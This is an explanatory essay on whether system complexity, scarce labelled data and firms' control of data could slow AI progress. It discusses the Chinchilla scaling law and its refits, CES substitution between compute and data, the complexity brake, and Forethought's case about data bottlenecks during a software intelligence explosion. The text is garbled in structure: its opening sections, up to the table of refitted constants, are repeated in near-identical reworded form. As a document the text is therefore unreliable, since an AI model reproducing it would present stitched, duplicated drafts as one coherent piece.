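# Could system complexity, scarce labelled data and data held by large technology firms slow AI progress?

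## What could slow AI progress, and what it means for a limit to bind

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. Developers have improved these models by adding parameters, training data and compute, the amount of calculation used in training, which is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They have also found better methods, so the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model than it used to. Whether progress can continue at the same speed is disputed. Three possible constraints that come up repeatedly are system complexity, scarce labelled data and data held by large technology firms.

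The complexity claim is that AI systems now have so many interacting parts that each improvement takes more people, experiments and time than the last. The labels claim is that the supply of labelled data may not keep up with demand, because people who can write good examples are few and expensive. Labelled data means examples to which a person or program has attached the right answer, a rating or a score. The ownership claim is that a handful of technology firms own much of the useful data, especially records of what people search for, click on, view and ask, and everyone else has to do without it.

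Each claim could be true without the others, and each limit would affect different developers. Growing complexity would slow all developers, rich or poor. Expensive labels would mostly hurt those who can't afford them. Data held by large firms would hold back their rivals but not the firms themselves.

### How a language model is made

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the network, which predicts each token from the ones before it. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. A shortage of labels therefore can't slow pretraining, though a shortage of text could. People who talk about "running out of data" often confuse the two. Pretraining produces a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes as "knowledge without behavior".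 It can continue a passage on almost any subject but does little on command.

Post-training turns the base model into something useful, and it relies on labelled data. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. These are costly because somebody has to write each response in full. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes less human work because annotators only compare answers and mark the better one, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, explains. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in an early test of RLHF, people preferred the resulting InstructGPT models to much larger base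 models on instruction-following tasks. Developers can also use a language model as the judge, which yields far more comparisons but may pass on the judge's biases.

A newer kind of reinforcement learning (RL) uses a program to check the outcome, for instance by running tests on a piece of code. No person has to judge each attempt, but somebody has to build the RL environment, the simulated workplace or problem setting in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores them. The scarce labour therefore shifts from writing answers to writing tasks and graders. *What Broke & Why* notes that this kind of training often uses no human preferences at all. But RL "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". If the model never solves a task, there is no success to reward, so pretraining or demonstrations must first get the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds.

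The claim about scarce labelled data thus concerns post-training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, says that capability gains increasingly come from this stage. The claim about data held by large technology firms could apply at any stage, since private documents and videos could be used in pretraining, and conversations with a popular chatbot could supply ratings and task ideas for post-training.

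Complexity makes it harder to fit the stages together. In production, teams rarely run the pipeline just once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes teams that keep revising their preference data, test prompts, safety policies and reward models. A change to one of these can disrupt the others, so somebody has to check that they still work together.

### Scarce, binding, slowing, stopping

A scarce input doesn't necessarily slow progress. An input is a binding constraint if its shortage is holding progress back now, so that spending more on it would help more than spending the same amount on anything else. Suppose a developer has a million dollars left to spend. If extra compute would improve the model more than extra expert-written answers, then expert answers aren't a binding constraint, however much they cost. They may become one once the developer has bought enough compute.

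Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, use "bind" in much this way about text. Unique tokens, the distinct text in a training set, bind when a developer has spare compute but a fixed stock of text. The developer can then use the extra compute only for a larger model, repeated passes over the same text, or changes to the training recipe.

Most limits, if they bind, slow progress without stopping it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives an example involving computing power rather than data in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A developer who needs less than about $30 million of computing can rent it with almost no wait. Above that, developers have to buy chips, which involves long negotiations and delivery times, and the largest projects need new data centres and chip plants that take years to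 build. Larger models still arrive, but less and less often. The claim that progress will stop completely is much stronger, because it requires that the missing input has no substitute.

Slowing can also be hard to see. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that limited high-quality internet text was a reason for AI progress to slow in 2025. On this account, progress was slower than it would have been with more text, but the overall pace held up because developers had turned to techniques like RL. If that is right, a steady trend refutes the claim that the limit would cause a visible slowdown by that date, but not the claim that it slowed progress.

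A limit may bind some developers but not the whole field. If one search company holds click records that its competitors lack, the competitors are constrained, but the company can go on improving its own models. A shortage of public text, by contrast, would affect every developer. A limit on some firms could also slow the whole field if it left few able to compete and so fewer people trying out ideas, but showing this would require separate evidence.

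### The Chinchilla scaling law

For pretraining there is a formula that puts numbers on some of this. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the following:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better.
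- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each token passes through the model once, so D here counts unique tokens.
- E is the error that would remain for a perfect predictor, because natural text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size. A sets how large this error is and α how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra error from limited training data, with B and β in the same roles.

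The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The law is usually named after Chinchilla, the model the team trained to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an older DeepMind model, used the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

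The law also implies that text starts to bind once compute has grown so much that the best balance of parameters and tokens needs more tokens than the developer can get. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so doubling the parameters takes as much compute as doubling the tokens. For a given amount of compute, the loss is therefore lowest when a further one per cent of either would reduce it equally, which happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that if α and β are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as compute grows. Chinchilla's ratio was 20. At a fixed ratio, twenty times the text goes with twenty times the parameters, and so with four hundred times the compute. Once text binds, the developer can still enlarge the model, which shrinks the size term, A/N^α, but the data term, B/D^β,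 stays the same. With one pass over fixed text and unchanged methods, the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β.

How much is more text worth? Take a training set of 15 trillion tokens, about ten times Chinchilla's. The data term is 410.7 divided by 15 trillion to the power 0.28, which is about 0.084. At 300 trillion tokens, a prominent estimate of the usable stock of public human-written text, it is about 0.036. So twenty times the text lowers the predicted loss by 0.048, out of a total of roughly 1.8. That looks like very little, but putting Gopher and Chinchilla into the same formula gives a gap of only about 0.057, and the real models behind that gap were more than seven points apart on MMLU. (They also differed in some training details, so the comparison is rough.)

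These figures are very uncertain because they extrapolate far beyond the fitted runs, which used 5 to 500 billion tokens. The largest run would have to be 30 times bigger to reach 15 trillion tokens and 600 times bigger to reach 300 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues warned of significant uncertainty when extrapolating this far.

The constants have problems too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the law. They found that the DeepMind team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to inflate the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, and that the team's fitting program had stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* also reports that the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, against about 20 for the refit, which agrees with how DeepMind actually trained Chinchilla. *Scaling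 Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contains a separate fit on C4, a different collection of web text. Putting each set of constants through the same sum gives:

| Constants | B | β | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | At 300 trillion | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.084 | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| The same, β unrounded | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.072 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
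| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2,085 | 0.3658 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1,488 | 0.3527 | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.022 |

On the later fits, the extra text helps less than half as much as the printed constants suggest. I would not rely on the exact figure from any row.

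## What could slow AI progress, and what it means for a limit to bind

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's numbers, called parameters, until the network predicts text well. Developers have improved these models by adding parameters, training data and compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They have also found better methods, so the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model than it used to. People disagree about whether progress can continue at the same speed. Three factors that are often said to be able to slow it are system complexity, scarce labelled data and large technology firms' control of data.

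The complexity claim is that AI systems now have so many interacting parts that each improvement takes more people, experiments and time than the one before. The labels claim is that the supply of labelled data may not keep up with demand, because people who can write good examples are few and expensive. Labelled data consists of examples to which a person or program has attached the right answer, a rating or a score. The ownership claim is that a handful of technology firms own much of the useful data, especially records of what people search, click, view and ask, and everyone else has to do without it.

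Each claim could be true without the others, and each limit would affect a different group of developers. Growing complexity would slow all developers, rich or poor. Expensive labels would mostly slow those who can't afford them. Data held inside large firms would slow their rivals but not the firms themselves.

### How a language model is made

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The developer trains the network to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. A shortage of labels can't slow pretraining, but a shortage of text could, and people who talk about "running out of data" often confuse the two. Pretraining produces a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes as "knowledge without behavior". It can continue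 a passage on almost any subject but does little on command.

Post-training, which turns the base model into something useful, is the stage that uses labels. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on demonstrations, each pairing an instruction with a good response. Demonstrations are expensive because somebody has to write the whole response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes less work from people, because annotators only compare answers and mark the better one, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in an early use of RLHF, people preferred the resulting InstructGPT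 models to much larger base models on instruction-following tasks. Developers can also use a language model as the judge, which yields far more comparisons but may pass on the judge's biases.

A newer kind of reinforcement learning (RL) uses a program to check the outcome, for instance by running tests on a piece of code. People don't have to judge each attempt, but they do have to build the RL environment, the simulated workplace or problem setting in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores them. The scarce labour therefore moves from writing answers to writing tasks and graders. *What Broke & Why* notes that this training often skips the preference stage entirely. However, RL "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". If the model never solves a task, there is no success to reward, so pretraining or demonstrations must first make the model able to solve it at least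 occasionally.

A shortage of labelled data would therefore affect post-training, which matters more than it used to. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the International AI Safety Report, says that capability gains increasingly come from post-training. Large technology firms' control of data could slow progress at any stage of training. Private documents and videos could be used in pretraining, and people's conversations with a popular chatbot could supply ratings and task ideas for post-training.

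System complexity adds to the work of fitting the pipeline's stages together. In production, the pipeline usually runs more than once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how preference data, test prompts, safety policies and reward models keep changing. A change to one of these can cause problems in the others, so somebody has to check for them.

### Scarce, binding, slowing, stopping

A binding constraint is an input whose shortage is holding back progress now, so spending more on it would help more than spending the same amount on anything else. Suppose a developer has a million dollars to spend. If extra compute would improve the model more than extra expert-written answers, then expert answers don't bind, however scarce or expensive they are. Expert answers may start to bind once the developer has bought enough compute.

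In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply "bind" to text in much this way. Unique tokens, the distinct text in a training set, bind when a developer has a fixed stock of text and compute to spare. The developer can then use the extra compute only for a larger model, repeated passes over the same text, or changes to the training recipe.

Most limits, if they bind, slow progress without stopping it. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives an example involving computing power. A developer who needs less than about $30 million of computing can rent it with almost no wait. Above that, developers have to buy chips, which involves long negotiations and deliveries, and the largest projects need new data centres and chip plants that take years to build. Larger models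 still arrive, but at longer intervals. Progress would stop only if nothing could replace the missing input, which is a much stronger claim.

A slowdown can also be hard to see. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that limited high-quality internet text was a reason for AI progress to slow in 2025. On this account, progress was slower than it would have been with more text, but the overall pace held up because developers had turned to techniques like RL. If that is right, a steady trend doesn't rule out that a limit was slowing progress. It does count against predictions of a visible slowdown by then.

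A limit may bind some developers without binding the whole field. If one search company holds click records that its competitors lack, the competitors are constrained, but the field may not be, because the company can keep improving its own models. A shortage of public text would affect every developer. A limit on some firms might also slow the whole field if it leaves few firms able to compete and so fewer people trying out ideas, but that claim needs its own evidence.

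### The Chinchilla scaling law

For pretraining there is a formula that puts numbers on some of this. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted the following:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better.
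- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each token passes through the model once, so D here counts unique tokens.
- E is the error that would remain for a perfect predictor, because natural text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size. A sets how large this error is and α how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra error from limited training data, with B and β in the same roles.

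The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. The law is usually named after Chinchilla, the model the team trained to test its advice. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an older DeepMind model trained with the same compute, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

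The law also implies that text binds once compute has grown so far that the best split between parameters and tokens needs more tokens than the developer can get. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so doubling the parameters takes as much extra compute as doubling the tokens. The split is best when a further one per cent of either would lower the loss equally, that is, when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that if α and β are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes as compute grows. Chinchilla's ratio was 20. At a fixed ratio, twenty times the text goes with twenty times the parameters, and so with four hundred times the compute. Once text binds, the developer can still shrink the size term by enlarging the model, but the data term stays fixed. With one pass over fixed text and unchanged methods,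 the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β.

How much is more text worth? Take a training set of 15 trillion tokens, about ten times Chinchilla's. The data term is 410.7 divided by 15 trillion to the power 0.28, which is about 0.084. At 300 trillion tokens, a prominent estimate of the usable stock of public human-written text, it is about 0.036. So twenty times the text lowers the predicted loss by 0.048, out of a total of roughly 1.8. That looks like very little, but putting Gopher and Chinchilla into the same formula gives a gap of only about 0.057, and the real models were more than seven points apart on MMLU. (They also differed in some training details, so the comparison is rough.)

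These figures should be discounted heavily. The fitted runs used 5 to 500 billion tokens, so 15 trillion is 30 times the largest run and 300 trillion is 600 times. Hoffmann and colleagues warned of significant uncertainty when extrapolating this far.

The constants have problems too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the law. They found that the DeepMind team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to inflate the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, and that the team's fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, which agrees with how DeepMind actually trained Chinchilla. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contains a separate fit on C4, a different collection of web text. Putting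 each set of constants through the same sum gives:

| Constants | B | β | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | At 300 trillion | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.084 | 0.036 | 0.048 |
| The same, β unrounded | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.072 | 0.031 | 0.042 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2,085 | 0.3658 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1,488 | 0.3527 | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.022 |

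On the later fits, the extra text is worth less than half of what the printed constants imply. Even a careful refit can't settle its value, because quite different curves fit the same points almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched four published sets of training runs for curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard method produced. When extended to 300 times the largest compute in the data, those curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

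The formula may also have the wrong form. It adds the size term to the data term, so extra text helps a small model as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured the loss across hundreds of runs and found that increasing model size and data together helps more than the sum allows. They raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k, so that L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E. On their own runs this cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.17% to 0.70%, but on a bigger public set it barely helped (2.46% to 2.31%). Xu and colleagues also found that the additive form fits poorly once training repeats the same text. If model size and data do interact, a fixed stock of text limits large models more than the table suggests.

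### Quantity, quality and coverage

The Chinchilla law represents data as a single number, D, which is too coarse for most of the arguments about data limits. Forethought instead distinguishes data quantity, quality and coverage, a division it credits to Herbie Bradley. Data quantity means more of the same kind of data, such as more encyclopedia articles or more RL coding environments at the same difficulty. Data quality means data that teaches the same skills at a higher standard, such as expert step-by-step solutions to hard maths problems, harder environments, or the old data with the worst of it filtered out. Data coverage means knowledge and skills that the existing data lacks. One of the essay's examples is a step-by-step record of an expert building a financial model in Excel, where earlier data held only finished models.

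In the formula, quantity is D. Quality changes the constants, and so the best way to use compute. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work that found that the optimal number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data is better. Coverage hardly appears, because L is an average over text resembling the training set, and a skill that never appears in that text adds almost nothing to the average. A developer could therefore bring the loss close to its minimum and still have a model that can't run a factory machine.

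A vast stock of text does not resolve concerns about coverage, and an expensive market for expert answers does not show that text is running out. The claim that scarce labelled data could slow progress is mostly about quality and coverage. The claim about data held by large technology firms seems strongest for coverage, where a firm holds records of behaviour that exist nowhere else. Forethought thinks that shortages of quantity and quality are already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. It also suspects that automating AI research may need better coverage, because code is abundant but examples of good research judgement are not. It offers no measurements to support either judgement.

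### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical arguments can show which assumptions lead to a slowdown, and whether it would be a one-off delay or a lasting drag, but not whether the assumptions hold. Estimates of the data stock have a narrower use. They show roughly how much text exists and, given a trend in the size of training sets, when demand would meet supply. They leave open what developers would lose at that point and how far better data or methods could make up for it.

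Controlled training experiments come closest to showing cause, because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Their weakness is scale. The models of Xu and colleagues have at most 1.4 billion parameters and train on at most 400 million unique tokens, thousands of times less text than the sets in the worked example. Even Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale. Small differences in set-up and curve fitting can also lead to significantly different conclusions, according to *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws. The survey found that papers often leave out the details needed to check those conclusions.

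Comparisons of finished models avoid the problem of scale, but they aren't controlled experiments. Researchers use them to estimate software progress, the gains in capability at fixed compute from better algorithms or better data. Epoch AI collected such estimates for pretraining, and their error bars ran from about 1.1 to 300 times less compute needed each year to reach the same capability. The estimates are uncertain partly because developers often don't disclose their training compute. Training reports and productivity studies give more detail about how particular teams work, but developers choose what to publish, and no report shows what model the team would have built with twice as many experts or half the complexity.

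Prices and interviews show that buyers want something and how much they will pay for it. Rising spending on expert data is equally consistent with a binding shortage and with one that money is successfully relieving. Telling these apart requires knowing what the same money would have bought elsewhere. Interviews help with that, though people who sell data have an interest in presenting it as important. Market and legal evidence can establish who holds which data and who may use it. It is much weaker on whether the data explains a firm's lead, because firms with a lot of data also tend to have money, engineers and chips.

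Past forecasts of a slowdown can be checked against what happened. But even when a forecast failed, the limit it was based on may have been real. Developers may have worked around it, perhaps because people had warned them about it, and the next limit may be harder to get past.

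## Arguments from theory: scarce inputs and growing complexity

A fixed stock of data matters less if extra compute can take its place. Economists study this kind of question with a production function, a formula that gives output from the amount of each input. A common choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. With compute K and data D as the inputs, a simple version is:

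Y = (0.5K^r + 0.5D^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, here the capability of the finished model, and the two 0.5s give compute and data equal weight. The exponent r sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). When the elasticity is close to zero, compute and data are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. When it is very high, a developer can replace one with the other almost freely.

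Suppose K and D both start at 1, so that Y is also 1, and a developer then buys more compute while data stays the same. Output becomes:

| Elasticity | r | 10 times the compute | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

(At r = 0 the formula turns into the square root of K × D.)

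The first row has a limit because K^−1 shrinks towards zero as compute grows. The data term stays at 0.5, so the bracket can't fall below 0.5 and output can't rise above 2. After the tenfold increase, one per cent more data would raise output by about 0.9%, and one per cent more compute by only 0.09%. Data is then the binding constraint unless one per cent more data costs more than ten times as much as one per cent more compute. At an elasticity of 2, the extra compute would instead add about 0.76% and the extra data 0.24%.

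The limit also assumes that training methods stay fixed. If a new method learns as much from one example as the old one did from two, the developer in effect has twice the data, and the limit rises from 2 to 4.

### What would settle the elasticity

Researchers would have to train models on many combinations of compute and data and find the combinations that reach the same score. Halving the data is a useful test because the result doesn't depend on the units of the score, unlike the 1.8 and 4.3 in the table. At an elasticity of 2, the developer in the example could make up for the loss with 67% more compute. At 0.5, no amount of compute would be enough.

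The Chinchilla law gives a partial answer for text because it is nearly a CES function. If its exponents α and β were both 0.3, the avoidable part of the loss would depend on parameters and tokens exactly as in a CES function with r = −0.3. The elasticity of substitution would then be about 0.77, which is below 1, the range in which a scarce input limits progress. But the law describes one pass over web text with an unchanged training recipe, and expert answers and RL environments could have quite different elasticities.

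Holding methods fixed also leaves out much of what matters, since developers keep improving them. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes experiments that would isolate how much of past software progress came from data, and others that would assign compute budgets at random. Such experiments would help show how fast the limit moves.

### The complexity brake and the burden of knowledge

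Better methods can raise a data limit only if researchers keep finding them. The complexity argument is that finding them gets harder.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves named the "complexity brake" in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They were answering Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake human intelligence by 2045 and thought that technological progress speeds itself up. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, copying brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. They argued that reaching a detailed understanding by 2045 would require science to accelerate enormously.

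The "complexity brake" is an argument against expecting AI progress to accelerate. *The Complexity Brake*, on Arnold Kling's blog, reprints the observation that a deeper understanding of natural systems usually takes more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. A computer contains billions of identical transistors, but evolution shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job. *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), on The Dish, includes the further point that neuroscientists find more variation between neurons the closer they look, so the brain gets harder to understand as they learn more.

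The economist Benjamin Jones had already described a related mechanism, the "burden of knowledge", which concerns researchers more than their subject. As knowledge accumulates, each new generation has more to learn before it can add anything. People can study for longer, which leaves fewer working years, or specialise more narrowly, which requires larger teams. In a 2009 paper, Jones found that inventors' age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork had all increased over time. He offered this as an explanation for why productivity growth didn't speed up in the twentieth century even though research effort grew enormously.

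Both arguments apply to AI development, where the stages of training affect one another and newcomers have more of the pipeline to learn each year. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* similarly claims that each further task costs more to solve as the price of scaling rises.

Kurzweil replied to Allen within a week in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen cited only an essay from 2001 and didn't address the arguments in Kurzweil's 2005 book. He argued that Allen and Greaves overestimated how much there is to understand about the brain. He estimated that the genome, which contains the brain's initial design, compresses to about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concerns the brain. Many software systems are larger. He attributed much of the brain's apparent complexity to repetition and learning, and argued that people can reproduce what the brain does without describing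 every neuron.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that engineers can model and simulate a system without understanding it. Cannon was thinking of brain scanning, which is not how language models were developed, but the general point has held up well. Developers have built programs that write software and pass exams without a detailed theory of the brain, or even of the networks they train. So whatever slows neuroscience has not been what limits AI progress, though other problems could still slow AI engineering.

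Jones's argument has a different weakness when applied to AI, which is that the burden of knowledge comes from how slowly people learn. Forethought notes that no human can have ten years' experience with a new technique, while an AI system could read everything about it and practise it in thousands of parallel copies. If AI systems take over more of the research, the burden should get lighter.

Growing difficulty doesn't by itself imply slower progress, because the effort may grow too. The writer Ramez Naam gave an example in which the work of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. A smaller exponent, or more time for the AI to work, would raise that figure. The theory doesn't determine how quickly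 research gets harder, but productivity studies can provide some evidence.

### Forethought's case that data slows progress without stopping it

Forethought published its essay on data bottlenecks on 8 September 2026. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow there, probably wrote it, as he makes much the same case in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in Transformer. The essay deals mainly with a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software, each generation speeds up the next, and compute stays roughly constant. It measures time from the point when an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers.

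According to the essay, the quantity of data is unlikely to matter much in that period. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, which the essay defines as reaching the same capability with less compute and less data. Researchers can also run many experiments on the same data. In the CES example, this is the case where better methods raise the limit.

Past software progress may have reduced the need for data less than that definition implies. The essay acknowledges that better data may account for a large part of the measured gains, and that it is unclear how much more efficiently language models now learn from each example. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* is more doubtful, attributing recent gains mainly to more and better data and the compute used to produce it.

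The first slowdown the essay expects comes from a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that developers can get from human experts or from things people have built. Examples include an expert's step-by-step design of an experiment and an RL environment in which a model must rebuild real software. Below the ceiling, developers improve their data by filtering out bad examples or paying for better ones. Above it, they have nothing to copy, so an AI system would have to use a lot of time and scarce compute to work out a better demonstration than any in its training data. Developers would then train the next system on the result.

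Forethought thinks data quality can keep rising past the human ceiling, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Human experts already build RL environments around tasks that they can't solve but can grade, and a model that succeeds on such a task produces a better example than any person could have written. Forethought also notes that data in many areas has been nearing the ceiling for some time. If software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

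The second slowdown is the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of posts, tutorials and code files. No such material will exist when AI systems invent a replacement. A few AI-written papers won't be enough, since current models need many varied examples to master a concept. An AI that matched human researchers on the old techniques could therefore do worse than them on its own inventions. Developers could address this by generating many examples or by making training more efficient. They could also avoid promising techniques that are hard for models to learn, but that would slow progress too.

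The essay says it would be surprising if these effects more than doubled the length of the explosion. Its conclusions about the period before an explosion are more tentative, and it acknowledges that data bottlenecks might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Skills learned through RL still seem to transfer only weakly to new tasks. If that continues, developers may have to construct data for most parts of the research process, perhaps by recording researchers' screens or building environments for every kind of task. This possible delay matters more for the present question than the conclusion about the explosion, because AI development is now in the earlier period.

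### Does "equally harder" mean "still accelerating"?

Forethought argues that neither the ceiling nor the tax prevents acceleration, because each makes every stage harder by about the same amount. In the essay's example, an intelligence explosion would take four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a bottleneck, these stages might take six months and one and a half months, so each would take 50% longer but the second would still be four times as fast as the first.

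The arithmetic is right if the handicap is the same at every step. If it isn't, the result depends on how much acceleration there was to begin with. In the example, the handicap would have to make the second step take more than six times as long before it became slower than the first. If the original steps were four months and three months, a handicap of a little over two on the second step would be enough. So if a forecaster expects only mild acceleration, a much smaller increase in the handicap would cancel it.

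A simple model of research makes the condition clearer. Let S be the efficiency of AI software. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of compute, research effort grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate of S is

g = θ × S^(λ − β)

Here θ sets the overall speed, λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder each advance is than the last. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling of S raises the growth rate by about 15%. Cutting θ by a third makes every step take 50% longer but leaves the 15% unchanged, which is Forethought's case. If the shortage of data instead raises β by 0.3, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 7%, so progress slows as S grows. The complexity brake is the claim that β is large, so the data and complexity arguments both depend on β.

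Forethought leaves β unchanged because no step above the ceiling can use the stock of human data. This shows that the loss of human data happens once, but not that replacing it is equally hard at every step. Better demonstrations may take more and more compute to work out, while compute is fixed. Checking them may also get harder as the work moves further from anything that people can judge, especially outside mathematics and code. On the other hand, the essay notes that if data has been getting gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, past trends already include that drag, and progress might speed up once developers are past it. Forethought considers a one-off slowdown the more natural model but has no measurement to support the choice.

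The original expectation of acceleration is also uncertain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses 2025 research on how far software gains depend on growing compute. That research estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given pretraining loss by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025 when compute grew as it actually did, but by a factor of only 155 when compute was held at 10^18 FLOP. With compute fixed, the time efficiency takes to double rises from about 7 months to about 13. The data essay accepts that such a slowdown would halve the estimate of λ/β, which has to exceed 1 for an explosion, and could very plausibly block one. It reasonably counts this as a compute bottleneck, so progress might not accelerate even if data were no obstacle.

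Estimates of the ratio vary. A summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that accounting for the compute used in research cuts the estimated returns by about a factor of three, to below 1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that previous analyses suggest an explosion is plausible but uncertain, and argues that some of them relied on overly conservative estimates. The notes on scale-dependent algorithms say that larger compute budgets may make new kinds of improvement possible, in which case future returns could be higher or lower than past ones suggest.

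### The objection about sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to pick up a new skill. Forethought estimates that today's language models learn from about five or six orders of magnitude more tokens than a person ever processes. A reader of Forethought's essay argued that a meaningful intelligence explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people do. Good researchers have taste, the judgement to pick experiments that will pay off, and they have to keep updating it as the field moves. A system that needs huge numbers of examples can't do this in a field that changed last month, because too few new examples exist.

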